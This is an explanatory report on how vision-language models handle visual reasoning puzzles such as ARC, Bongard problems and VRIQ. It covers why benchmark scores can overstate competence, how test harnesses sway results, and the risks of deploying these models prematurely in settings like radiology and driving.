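# Overestimating the Reasoning of Vision-Language Models and the Risk of Premature Deployment

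## What are vision-language models and visual puzzle tests?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that takes images and text as input and produces text. In driving systems, VLMs also produce actions. A user can give a VLM a photograph and ask what it shows, or a chest X-ray and ask what is wrong with the patient. Recent versions of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen all accept images. VLMs already read documents, operate web pages and help control robots and cars, according to the survey *Frontier Vision-Language Models* by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025).

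Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks consist of visual puzzles, in which the solver must find a rule in shapes, grids or pictures and apply it. Psychologists have used such puzzles since the 1930s to estimate how well people reason. Whether a high score shows that a model reasons well, and would also do so about X-rays or traffic, depends partly on how the model works and what the puzzles measure.

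### From picture to answer

The standard design has three parts, which *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) sets out compactly. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what is there. A small network called a projector or connector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted patches and the words of the question as one long sequence, and produces the answer piece by piece. For an image x and a question q:

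answer = LM( [ P(E(x)) ; emb(q) ] )

Here E is the encoder, P is the projector, emb(q) is the sequence of vectors for the words of the question, and LM is the language model. The semicolon joins the two sequences end to end. In LLaVA, a widely studied open model, the encoder produces 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the projector expands each vector to 4,096 numbers. Other models, such as Idefics2, also reduce the number of vectors at this stage, in its case from 576 to 64.

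The newest commercial models depart from this scheme. Their developers train a single network on text, images, audio and video together, which shrinks or removes the separate projector, so findings about projectors may not apply to them. Most of these models still answer in text.

Many current models also write a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text becomes part of the model's input, so each new step builds on the question, the picture and everything the model has written so far.

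### Where information from the picture can drop out

A vision-language model can give a wrong answer about a picture for different reasons. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives the example of a red traffic light. The model's internal vectors may never have represented the light as red, in which case the model needs a better encoder. Or the vectors may have represented it correctly, but the language model failed to use that information when it generated the answer, so a better encoder would not help. A user who sees only the wrong answer cannot tell which happened.

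The connector is one place where visual information may be lost. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, examined it in three small open models. For each image, they found the other images with the closest vectors before and after the connector, and measured how many were the same. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept roughly half of these neighbours, and Qwen2.5-VL only about a tenth. Losing neighbours does not necessarily make the vectors less useful. When the researchers used the vectors to search a collection of bird photographs, LLaVA and Idefics2 did worse with the vectors from after the connector, while Qwen2.5-VL did better, with a correct top result in 10.7% of searches, up from 4.2%.

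Their other method comes closer to showing that the conversion loses information. They trained a separate network to rebuild the original patch vectors from the converted ones and looked at where it failed. In one case, LLaVA had to read the fifth number in a photograph and wrongly answered "18". The network did poorly at rebuilding several of the patches that held the right answer.

A model can also fail to use visual information that gets through the connector, because the rest of the model works largely in language. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested models on matching corresponding parts of images. The models did much better on familiar things that have names than on unfamiliar ones, even where their internal vectors held enough information to solve the task. Training on the task itself reduced this dependence on names.

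Some visual tasks are hard to put into words. In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a puzzle in which tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. A person follows each line by eye. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview described the routes in words ("curves down", "runs along the bottom"), switched lines at a crossing, and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model loses fine spatial detail when it compresses the picture into language. This is an interpretation of the model's answers and written reasoning, though it fits the results on naming.

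Long chains of reasoning may add to the problem. Attention weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the input influences the next piece of output. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports that as reasoning grew longer, the models it covers put less weight on the image and more on the user's instructions. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports a similar shift towards the model's own reasoning text. However, attention weights are only a rough guide to what a model uses, and long reasoning can help on balance. On the puzzles of Chen and colleagues, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2%, while the non-reasoning version scored 19.5%.

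The language model can also give an answer without using the picture if the wording of the question makes that answer likely.

### Three families of visual puzzle

**Raven's Progressive Matrices** are the oldest of the three. John C. Raven and Lionel Penrose developed them in 1936 to study the origins of differences in mental ability. Each item is a pattern with a piece missing, often a grid of three rows and three columns, and the solver picks the missing piece from six to eight options. In an easy item, the number of dots might increase from one to three across each row, while the outline around them changes from circle to square to triangle down each column. The missing piece at the bottom right is then a triangle with three dots. Raven wanted to measure the ability to think clearly and make sense of complexity, separately from what a person has learned. Psychologists now use the test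 mainly to estimate fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

**Bongard problems** come from a 1967 book on pattern recognition by the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard. Each problem shows twelve simple black-and-white drawings, six on the left and six on the right, and the solver must state in words what separates the two groups. In problem 8, for example, the shapes in one group are all at the right of their frames, and those in the other group are all at the left. Bongard built the problems for machines. According to *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2018), he wanted to illustrate the difficulties that an intelligent vision system has to overcome.

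Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* that Raven's matrices demand deeper logic about features that are easy to see, while Bongard problems often require the solver to discover a new visual feature on the spot, such as the direction of the narrow "neck" in a shape. People find Bongard problems hard too. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) gave 99 of them to volunteers, who solved about 47 on average.

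**The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC)** is the most prominent of the three in current AI research. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids on average, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new starting grid and must construct the matching result from scratch, with every cell correct. In one task, the rule is to move a red object towards a blue one until the two touch.

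Chollet designed ARC around a particular definition of intelligence. He objected to measuring skill alone, because a developer can produce skill at almost any fixed task with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Schematically, each task contributes the expected value of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

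where generalisation difficulty reflects how far the test goes beyond what the system practised, priors are what it knew at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received in training. ARC tries to hold the lower half of this fraction down. Its tasks need only elementary notions of objects, counting and geometry, and the test tasks should be new to both the system and its developers. But nobody computes the fraction when they report an ARC result. The published score is just the share of tasks solved.

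The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and the best models can solve almost all of it, which led to two harder successors. In nearly all ARC evaluations, the model receives each grid as a table of numbers from 0 to 9, one for each colour. It receives no picture in these evaluations, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, so a high score is no evidence of how well the image encoder works.

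### What a score measures

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, the score a person or model obtains on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. The score can overstate that ability when a solver gets the right answer by an unintended route, or understate it when a solver understands the rule but makes a mistake in applying it.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, looked for such a gap on 400 public ARC tasks. They reasoned that someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. So they had five leading models write the rule as a program, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. The models solved 63% to 89% of the tasks on the ordinary test, but passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58%.

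Some of that drop is expected, because a solver with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. But that does not explain why the models frequently contradicted their own rule on tasks where they had already written it correctly as a program.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A bathroom scale gives precise and repeatable readings, but it would have no construct validity as a test of fitness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that ARC is built so tightly around one class of abstraction puzzle that it may measure aptitude for that class, and not general intelligence. Chollet himself listed validity among ARC's weaknesses. He used the term to mean how well scores predict performance outside the test, and he wrote that nobody had yet established this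 for ARC.

A shortcut is a pattern that lets a model answer test questions correctly without the reasoning the test was built to require. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use the shapes' locations and nothing useful about their appearance.

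The ordinary test could not have revealed this because its images came from the same source as the training images. A network that recognises shapes and one that relies on position get the same score on such a test, and their scores differ only when the test changes the position.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly in X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. The network was an image classifier, not a VLM, but the error could affect any system that learns from examples. They recommend that researchers rule out a shortcut before crediting a network with a higher ability, though they do not claim that networks cannot have such abilities.

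### From a puzzle score to a deployment

A high-stakes setting is one where a wrong answer can cause death, injury or other serious harm that is hard to undo. Medical diagnosis and driving are the main examples here. Going from a puzzle score to using a model in such a setting takes four steps, and each rests on its own assumption.

1. **A model gets a high score on a visual puzzle benchmark.** To take the score at face value, one must assume that the puzzles were new to the model and that it worked from the pictures. Neither is safe by default. Beger, Yi and Mitchell note that some developers trained their models on public ARC tasks, and most ARC scores come from tables of numbers.

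2. **Someone claims that the model has a general ability to reason about what it sees.** This assumes construct validity. It also assumes that a model which answers correctly has understood the way a person would. Tests made for people can rely on a few questions because people tend to misunderstand things in familiar ways. A model may misunderstand in ways that the test's designers never thought to check.

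3. **Others expect the model to be reliable in a different field, such as radiology.** Now the assumption is that the ability transfers. For people there is some support for this, since scores on reasoning tests predict success at many other mental tasks. Chollet cited that evidence when he suggested that a system able to solve ARC at a human level would be widely useful, but he called the suggestion highly speculative. He compared it to the hope, in the 1970s, that progress in computer chess would bring progress in thinking generally.

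4. **An organisation decides to deploy the model.** Even a model that does transfer its ability will make some errors. The decision assumes that these are rare enough for the harm they can do, under the conditions of actual use, or that someone will catch them in time.

Different people may take each step of this argument, so none of them has to believe all of it. A developer may publish the score, a journalist may turn it into a claim about reasoning, and a hospital manager may act on the claim without having seen the puzzles. Each can be careful about their own step and still rely on an assumption that nobody has checked.

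If one of the assumptions fails, the puzzle score is not evidence for or against the model's ability to diagnose or drive, and the evidence has to come from tests of the task itself. Premature deployment means using a system in real decisions before there is evidence that it is safe and effective for that use. A deployment can therefore be premature even if the system later turns out to work well, because the people who approved it had no good grounds for expecting that at the time.

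## How well do current models solve visual puzzles?

By December 2026, the best models solve nearly every puzzle in the first two versions of ARC, and with the right software around them they also master the third. The models receive those puzzles as numbers. Results on puzzles given as pictures are older and lower, and they vary much more. In VRIQ, a broad comparison that includes leading models from mid-2026, the same model can come close to human accuracy on one kind of puzzle and close to chance on another.

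### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of Chollet's original test but uses harder rules. People with no training can still solve all of its tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the tests, runs a yearly competition in which each entry must work offline on limited hardware. The winning score was 24.03% in 2025. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with 91.25%. Three other teams also passed the 85% needed to unlock the grand prize. Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026), so he could not have tuned his system to those puzzles.

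In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes another high-ranking entry, which he built on a freely available language model. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs that turn one grid into the other. Another copy inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses different puzzles from the final ranking.

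The method benefits from the solved examples that come with each ARC puzzle. These examples all follow the puzzle's hidden rule, so a program that gets one wrong must be wrong. Most practical problems don't come with such a check, so a radiologist, for example, can't test a reading of an unfamiliar X-ray this way.

Commercial models, which do not have to run on the competition's hardware, score a little higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. All three score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Neither test now distinguishes much between the leading models, and the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027.

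### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed examples with small two-dimensional games. The player receives no instructions or stated goal and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score compares the player's efficiency with a human baseline, so a model that reaches the goal after many wasted moves gets less credit. Human players can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, because most people also waste moves.

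A game lasts for many moves, so a model's performance depends heavily on what it can remember from one move to the next. That depends on the harness, the software that supplies the model's memory, tools and input format during a test. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games using two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

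The lower score came from the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which condenses the conversation when it gets too long and preserves the model's reasoning between moves in a form the tester cannot read. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upwards. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the Standard run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

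OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders identify two problems with the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only a record of past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model eventually lost the record of its early moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much text.

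Bigio and Sanders argue that these settings give a fairer test because OpenAI uses them in its own products. OpenAI gains from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support their argument. ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness to make weaknesses visible and comparisons between companies fair. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. He concedes that using different settings for different companies may make comparisons less equal, and asks testers to report the settings and the cost.

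A harness can also give the model a method of working. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one that gives the model a programming environment for simulating the game. The model has to predict the result of each batch of moves and then compare the prediction with what happened. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the same public games where it had scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's test. Anyone can study the public games in advance, so this is weaker evidence than a score on hidden games. It does show that the 13.3% was a poor measure of what could be built with the model.

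The harness's effect is easy to overlook when others repeat a score. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". News reports then compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges that its own coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8% for two months.

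Later models have raised both numbers. The table combines figures from ARC Prize and Faisal.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

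Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with the adapter. To learn from these scores, an organisation therefore has to know which set-up its own product would use.

### What a number-grid score can show about seeing

An ARC-AGI-3 game looks like a simple video game to a person, but the models in these tests receive no picture of it. OpenAI explains that after each move they get a text version of the screen, in which symbols stand for the coloured cells. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, like those on the two earlier versions, therefore don't measure how well the image encoder works.

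These high scores are still good evidence that current models can reason about space when they have an exact description of the layout. A table of numbers doesn't mark a block of 3s as one object, or indicate that the block is symmetrical or has moved two cells to the left. The model has to work that out, then find the rule and apply it correctly. But the scores are not evidence that a model could recover the layout from a photograph, where edges blur and objects overlap, and recovering the layout is a large part of reading a chest X-ray.

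According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol completed *Pokémon FireRed* with a harness that gave it only images of the screen. So the model could extract enough from images to get through a long task. But a player who misreads a screen can usually try again, so we can't tell from a completed game how often the model misread one.

### Puzzles that models receive as pictures

At the start of 2026, leading models did badly on picture puzzles that children can solve. The BabyVision test of Chen and colleagues has 388 questions of 22 types, based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The questions need very little language. Adults answered 94.1% correctly, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered 49.7%. In a pilot comparison, that model was about 20% behind six-year-olds.

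Tracing was especially hard for the models. On puzzles about connecting lines, adults scored 89.5%, GPT-5.2 scored 31.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13.2%. Gemini did far better at counting clusters, scoring 66.7% compared with 88.9% for adults. Part of the gap may be because the models had to answer in words, while people often solve such puzzles by drawing. When Chen and colleagues let image-generating models draw their answers, they saw promising but unreliable results on tracing.

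Google and OpenAI have both replaced these models several times since, so 49.7% describes the state of the art in early 2026 and should not be treated as a current score.

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested newer models on 1,391 multiple-choice puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. In the five types of puzzle, the solver must imagine an object in three dimensions, recognise a rotated figure, find the missing piece of a matrix, pick the odd one out, or choose the next item in a sequence. Each type comes in an abstract version, with geometric shapes, and a natural version, with everyday objects and scenes.

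The test covered 21 models. Seventeen of them, mostly older or smaller, averaged 26.8% on the abstract puzzles, which is close to guessing. Three more were the newest leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI at the time. The last was OpenAI's older o3, which the researchers used to test the effect of software tools. The table gives the accuracy of the three newest models in per cent, with abstract puzzles before the slash and natural puzzles after it. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures are for high reasoning effort.

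| Puzzle type | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D visualisation | 35.2 / 55.0 | 23.8 / 50.5 | 44.8 / 55.0 | 85.0 / 96.7 |
| Figure rotation | 55.1 / 80.4 | 76.8 / 74.2 | 84.8 / 35.1 | 93.3 / 98.3 |
| Matrix | 60.3 / 89.7 | 46.1 / 86.3 | 80.1 / 80.1 | 88.3 / 96.7 |
| Odd one out | 30.2 / 96.0 | 60.4 / 89.9 | 65.1 / 79.9 | 91.7 / 98.3 |
| Sequence | 25.6 / 70.0 | 27.8 / 82.0 | 79.7 / 85.0 | 93.3 / 98.3 |
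| Average | 41.3 / 78.2 | 47.0 / 76.6 | 70.9 / 67.0 | 90.3 / 97.7 |

A buyer who saw only average scores would miss how much the results of two leading models vary with the type of image. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found the odd one out among everyday objects in 96.0% of cases, almost as often as people did, but in only 30.2% of cases among abstract shapes. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern on rotation, scoring 84.8% on abstract figures and 35.1% on natural images.

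Some of these differences could be noise. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran each model once per puzzle, and the margin of error for a single score is about 3 to 10 points either way. The human figures come from 20 volunteers, who had no time limit and each answered 30 questions. Even so, gaps of 50 or 60 points are much too large to be noise.

The software around a model also affects how well it solves visual puzzles. By itself, o3 averaged 55.8% on the natural puzzles. With software that let it crop, zoom and rotate the images and run programs, it averaged 82.7%, and its score on natural rotation puzzles rose from 40.2% to 91.8%. Even with these tools, it scored only 35.2% on abstract 3D puzzles. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran the tool experiment only on o3, so the scores in the table may understate what a product with such tools could do.

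### Errors of perception and errors of reasoning

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried to separate errors in reading the pictures from errors in reasoning with DiagVRIQ, a set of 209 of their natural-image puzzles. They chose puzzles that could be described in words without giving away the rule. Each model had to describe the puzzle as if to someone who could not see it, then reason, then answer. GPT-5.2 judged each description against a reference that people had checked.

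A model's overall accuracy then splits into two parts:

P(right) = P(good description) × P(right | good description) + P(bad description) × P(right | bad description)

The vertical bar means "given". Claude Opus 5 described 85.6% of the puzzles correctly and answered 91.1% of those correctly. The figures were 84.7% and 88.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 92.3% and 90.7% for the older GPT-4o. The three models therefore missed about 9% to 12% of the puzzles they had described correctly. Opus 5 made about 19 errors, and about 16 of them came after a correct description. It isn't clear that a better description would have prevented those.

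By the same formula, a failed description hardly predicted a wrong answer for the two newer models, which complicates this reading. Opus 5 answered about 27 of 30 puzzles correctly after a failed description, and Sol about 28 of 32. GPT-4o answered only about 2 of 16 correctly in the same situation, as one would expect if it had misread them. The newer models may have used details of the picture that they left out of the description, or the judge may have been too strict. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that a failed description is not a reliable sign of failed perception.

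The judge also disagreed with human checkers on 6% of Opus 5's descriptions and 8% of Sol's. These rates are not far below the error rate the method is meant to explain, so some apparent reasoning errors may have begun with a misread picture. The finding that good descriptions do not guarantee good answers probably still holds, but the exact split between perception and reasoning errors is not very reliable.

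Another experiment gave the models the reference description along with the picture. LLaVA gained 41.7 points on the sequence puzzles, so a lack of usable visual information had been holding it back. GPT-4o gained between 2.0 and 5.9 points, depending on the type of puzzle, and still got roughly 10% to 17% of the puzzles wrong. The experiment did not include Opus 5 or Sol. DiagVRIQ also leaves out the rotation and 3D puzzles, because words cannot adequately describe their contents, so it cannot show how much of the models' trouble with those puzzles comes from perception. The 3D puzzles were among the hardest for the leading models.

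### The same models on numbers and on pictures

Several models in VRIQ also have ARC-AGI-2 scores, which allows a rough comparison. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 solved 88.3% of ARC-AGI-2's number-grid puzzles (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), but 46.1% of VRIQ's abstract matrices and 27.8% of its abstract sequences. GPT-5.6 Sol was more consistent, with 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and about 80% on both of these VRIQ puzzle types.

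Difficulty in reading the shapes is a more likely explanation for Opus 5's results than harder logic. Harder logic is unlikely because VRIQ offers a choice of answers, while ARC requires a complete grid with every cell correct, and people solved about nine in ten of the VRIQ puzzles in question. Opus 5 also scored 82.0% on sequences of everyday objects, which fits the earlier finding that models do better on things that have names. Practice may also have played a part, because developers can train on public ARC tasks and have good reason to do so.

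The comparison also isn't controlled. The two tests use different puzzles, and VRIQ matches its abstract and natural puzzles by type, not item by item, so the natural ones may simply be easier. People also found them easier. Sol's poor score on natural rotation also goes against a simple rule that familiar objects help.

Models released since then may well do better on pictures. The best score on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 81.2% between September and November 2026, but the models received the screens as text, so the improvement cannot show whether the weaknesses that VRIQ found in mid-2026 remain. To find out, researchers would have to give the newest models the same puzzles both as pictures and as exact descriptions.

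## Does a correct answer show the intended reasoning?

A correct answer to a grid puzzle shows that the solver's rule worked on one grid. Several rules can work on the same grid, and some fail on the next. Beger and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute therefore compared the rules that people and three AI models gave for their answers, as well as the answers themselves.

The study used ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC built around 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, and the study counts each test grid as a task, for a total of 480. As recently as 2023, *The ConceptARC Benchmark* reported that no AI system came close to human accuracy on this kind of puzzle.

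### How the study worked

The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model received the tasks once as tables of numbers and once as images. Both times, it had to state the rule in plain language and write out the finished grid as numbers. In some runs it could also write and run Python programs, called "tools" in the study. The human answers came from the 2023 study, whose volunteers saw the tasks as images and built their grids in an editor.

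With text input, medium reasoning effort and no tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, while people got 73%. Gemini scored 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. Claude often wrote its grids in the wrong format, and would have scored 72.5% if the researchers had accepted them.

The team then sorted the rules by hand into three classes. A correct-intended rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the puzzle's designers intended. A correct-unintended rule also fits the demonstrations, but through some other pattern. An incorrect rule does not fit them. The sorting takes judgement. When four team members independently classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

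### Four rules for one puzzle

In one task, each grid contains several coloured objects, and the top and bottom ones disappear. The models worked from text at medium effort. The solvers explained the task as follows.

| Solver | Rule, in short | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the highest and lowest coloured regions | Correct-intended |
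| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule depends on the arbitrary numbers that stand for the colours, so it can fit the demonstrations and then fail. As a simplified example, suppose a demonstration has four objects of equal size, with colour numbers 1, 5, 6 and 2 from top to bottom. Removing the two lowest numbers happens to remove the top and bottom objects. If the next grid has the order 6, 1, 2, 5, the same rule removes the two middle objects instead. In the real task, Gemini's rule fitted every demonstration but produced a wrong test grid.

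An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. Another task shows a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent colour numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. For a row of 2, 5, 8 this gives 5, which is correct. For 5, 2, 8 it also gives 5, but the correct answer is 2. Claude's answer on the test grid was right, so it counts as a success in the accuracy score.

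Testing more grids doesn't always expose such a rule. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the shape at the bottom of the pile as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule worked for the demonstrations and would have worked for the puzzle's other test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape were mostly uncovered.

### What the accuracy scores hid

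Beger and colleagues compared the three models' rules in the runs with medium effort and tools. With text input, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If those rules resembled the rest, about 9% of the rules behind people's correct grids would be unintended or incorrect. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the share would be about 26%, close to o3's.

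The study's percentages also allow a comparison between how often a model got the grid right and how often it stated the intended rule:

P(intended rule) = P(right grid) × P(intended rule | right grid) + P(wrong grid) × P(intended rule | wrong grid)

For o3 with text, this is 0.756 × 0.727 + 0.244 × 0.094, or about 57%. The table gives the results for all three models as percentages.

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
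|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

With text, o3 and Gemini produced correct grids more often than they found the intended rule, by 18 and 14 points respectively. Claude was an exception because it often stated the intended rule but then got the grid wrong. With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid.

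Models that receive exact numbers have little to misread, so their accuracy overstates their grasp of the rules when they get correct grids from accidental patterns. Models that receive images often misread them, so many correct rules lead to wrong grids. The researchers found signs of misreading in 49% of o3's image answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Typically the model got the size of the grid wrong, put an object slightly out of place or confused two colours.

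Without tools, more reasoning did not help o3 with images. It scored 6.7% at low effort and 5.6% at medium effort. Tools raised the medium-effort score to 29.2%, probably because o3 could then use image-analysis software to measure the grid.

Other work also suggests that perception is a weak spot. *VisGym* (2026) converted four visual tasks into text and found that GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high with the text versions. GPT-5 did worse with text on one task, matchstick equations, probably because the conversion distorted the shapes of the digits. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that puzzles like ARC mostly test abstraction close to perception, where even a five-year-old benefits from 500 million years of evolution. On this view, a model that fails these puzzles may still be able to reason.

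Partial success remained common in newer models. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could learn a rule or procedure from images and apply it to new ones. The best model, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, completed only 26.5% of the 102 tasks. Scores with partial credit were much higher, because models often failed a task by missing a single row or coordinate.

Developers need to know about such hidden ability because it shows that they should work on perception. It helps users much less, because a model that has learned what a tumour looks like but misplaces it on the scan still gives the surgeon a wrong location.

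### Does the rule hold on ten grids?

If a model has found the right rule, it should be able to apply it repeatedly. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the original concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids. A program assembled the puzzles by combining a scene, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them, and people then checked the puzzles.

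The researchers gave the puzzles as text to eight open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. So in about 70% of the puzzles, it solved some grids and failed others that followed the same rule.

Careless errors explain part of this, since a solver that makes a mistake on 5% of grids would get all ten right only 60% of the time. Partial rules and shortcuts could explain the rest, but Mondorf and colleagues did not classify the models' stated rules, so the study cannot separate these causes. Unsolvable grids are unlikely to be the main problem, because in 69% of the puzzles each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model.

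Qwen3.5-27B scored much higher on the original ConceptARC (86.7%) than on the new puzzles, which the researchers judged to be no harder. They suspect that some models had seen the original puzzles in training, since those have been public since 2023. But the new puzzles also differ in style. They show counts as stripes laid over the grid, which may be less familiar than the separate bars in the original, and the model's score on counting fell from 91% to 33%.

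In another experiment, the researchers trained a small network from scratch on the three demonstrations for each puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 demonstrations, it did so in 58%. More demonstrations rule out more accidental patterns, but they also give the network more practice.

Mondorf and colleagues also found evidence in the models' favour when they examined the internal vectors that Qwen3.5-27B had formed after reading the demonstrations. They measured how often a puzzle's vector was closer to that of a puzzle with the same label than to that of a puzzle with a different label, where chance would give 50%. The figure peaked at 73% when the labels were actions, such as recolouring or moving an object. At the same point in the network, it was 64% when the labels were concepts. The model had therefore formed categories that go beyond the look of a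 particular grid, though they match the designers' concepts less well than the actions. It is still unknown whether the model uses these categories to produce its answers.

### Do written explanations show how a model reached its answer?

The ConceptARC results depend on what the models wrote about their own answers. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of cases for every model, with both text and images. The rules therefore describe the answers, but the models may not have used them to find those answers, because a model could work out the grid in some other way and then write a rule that fits. This seems unlikely in Gemini's case, since a rule made up to sound plausible would hardly involve sorting shapes by colour number.

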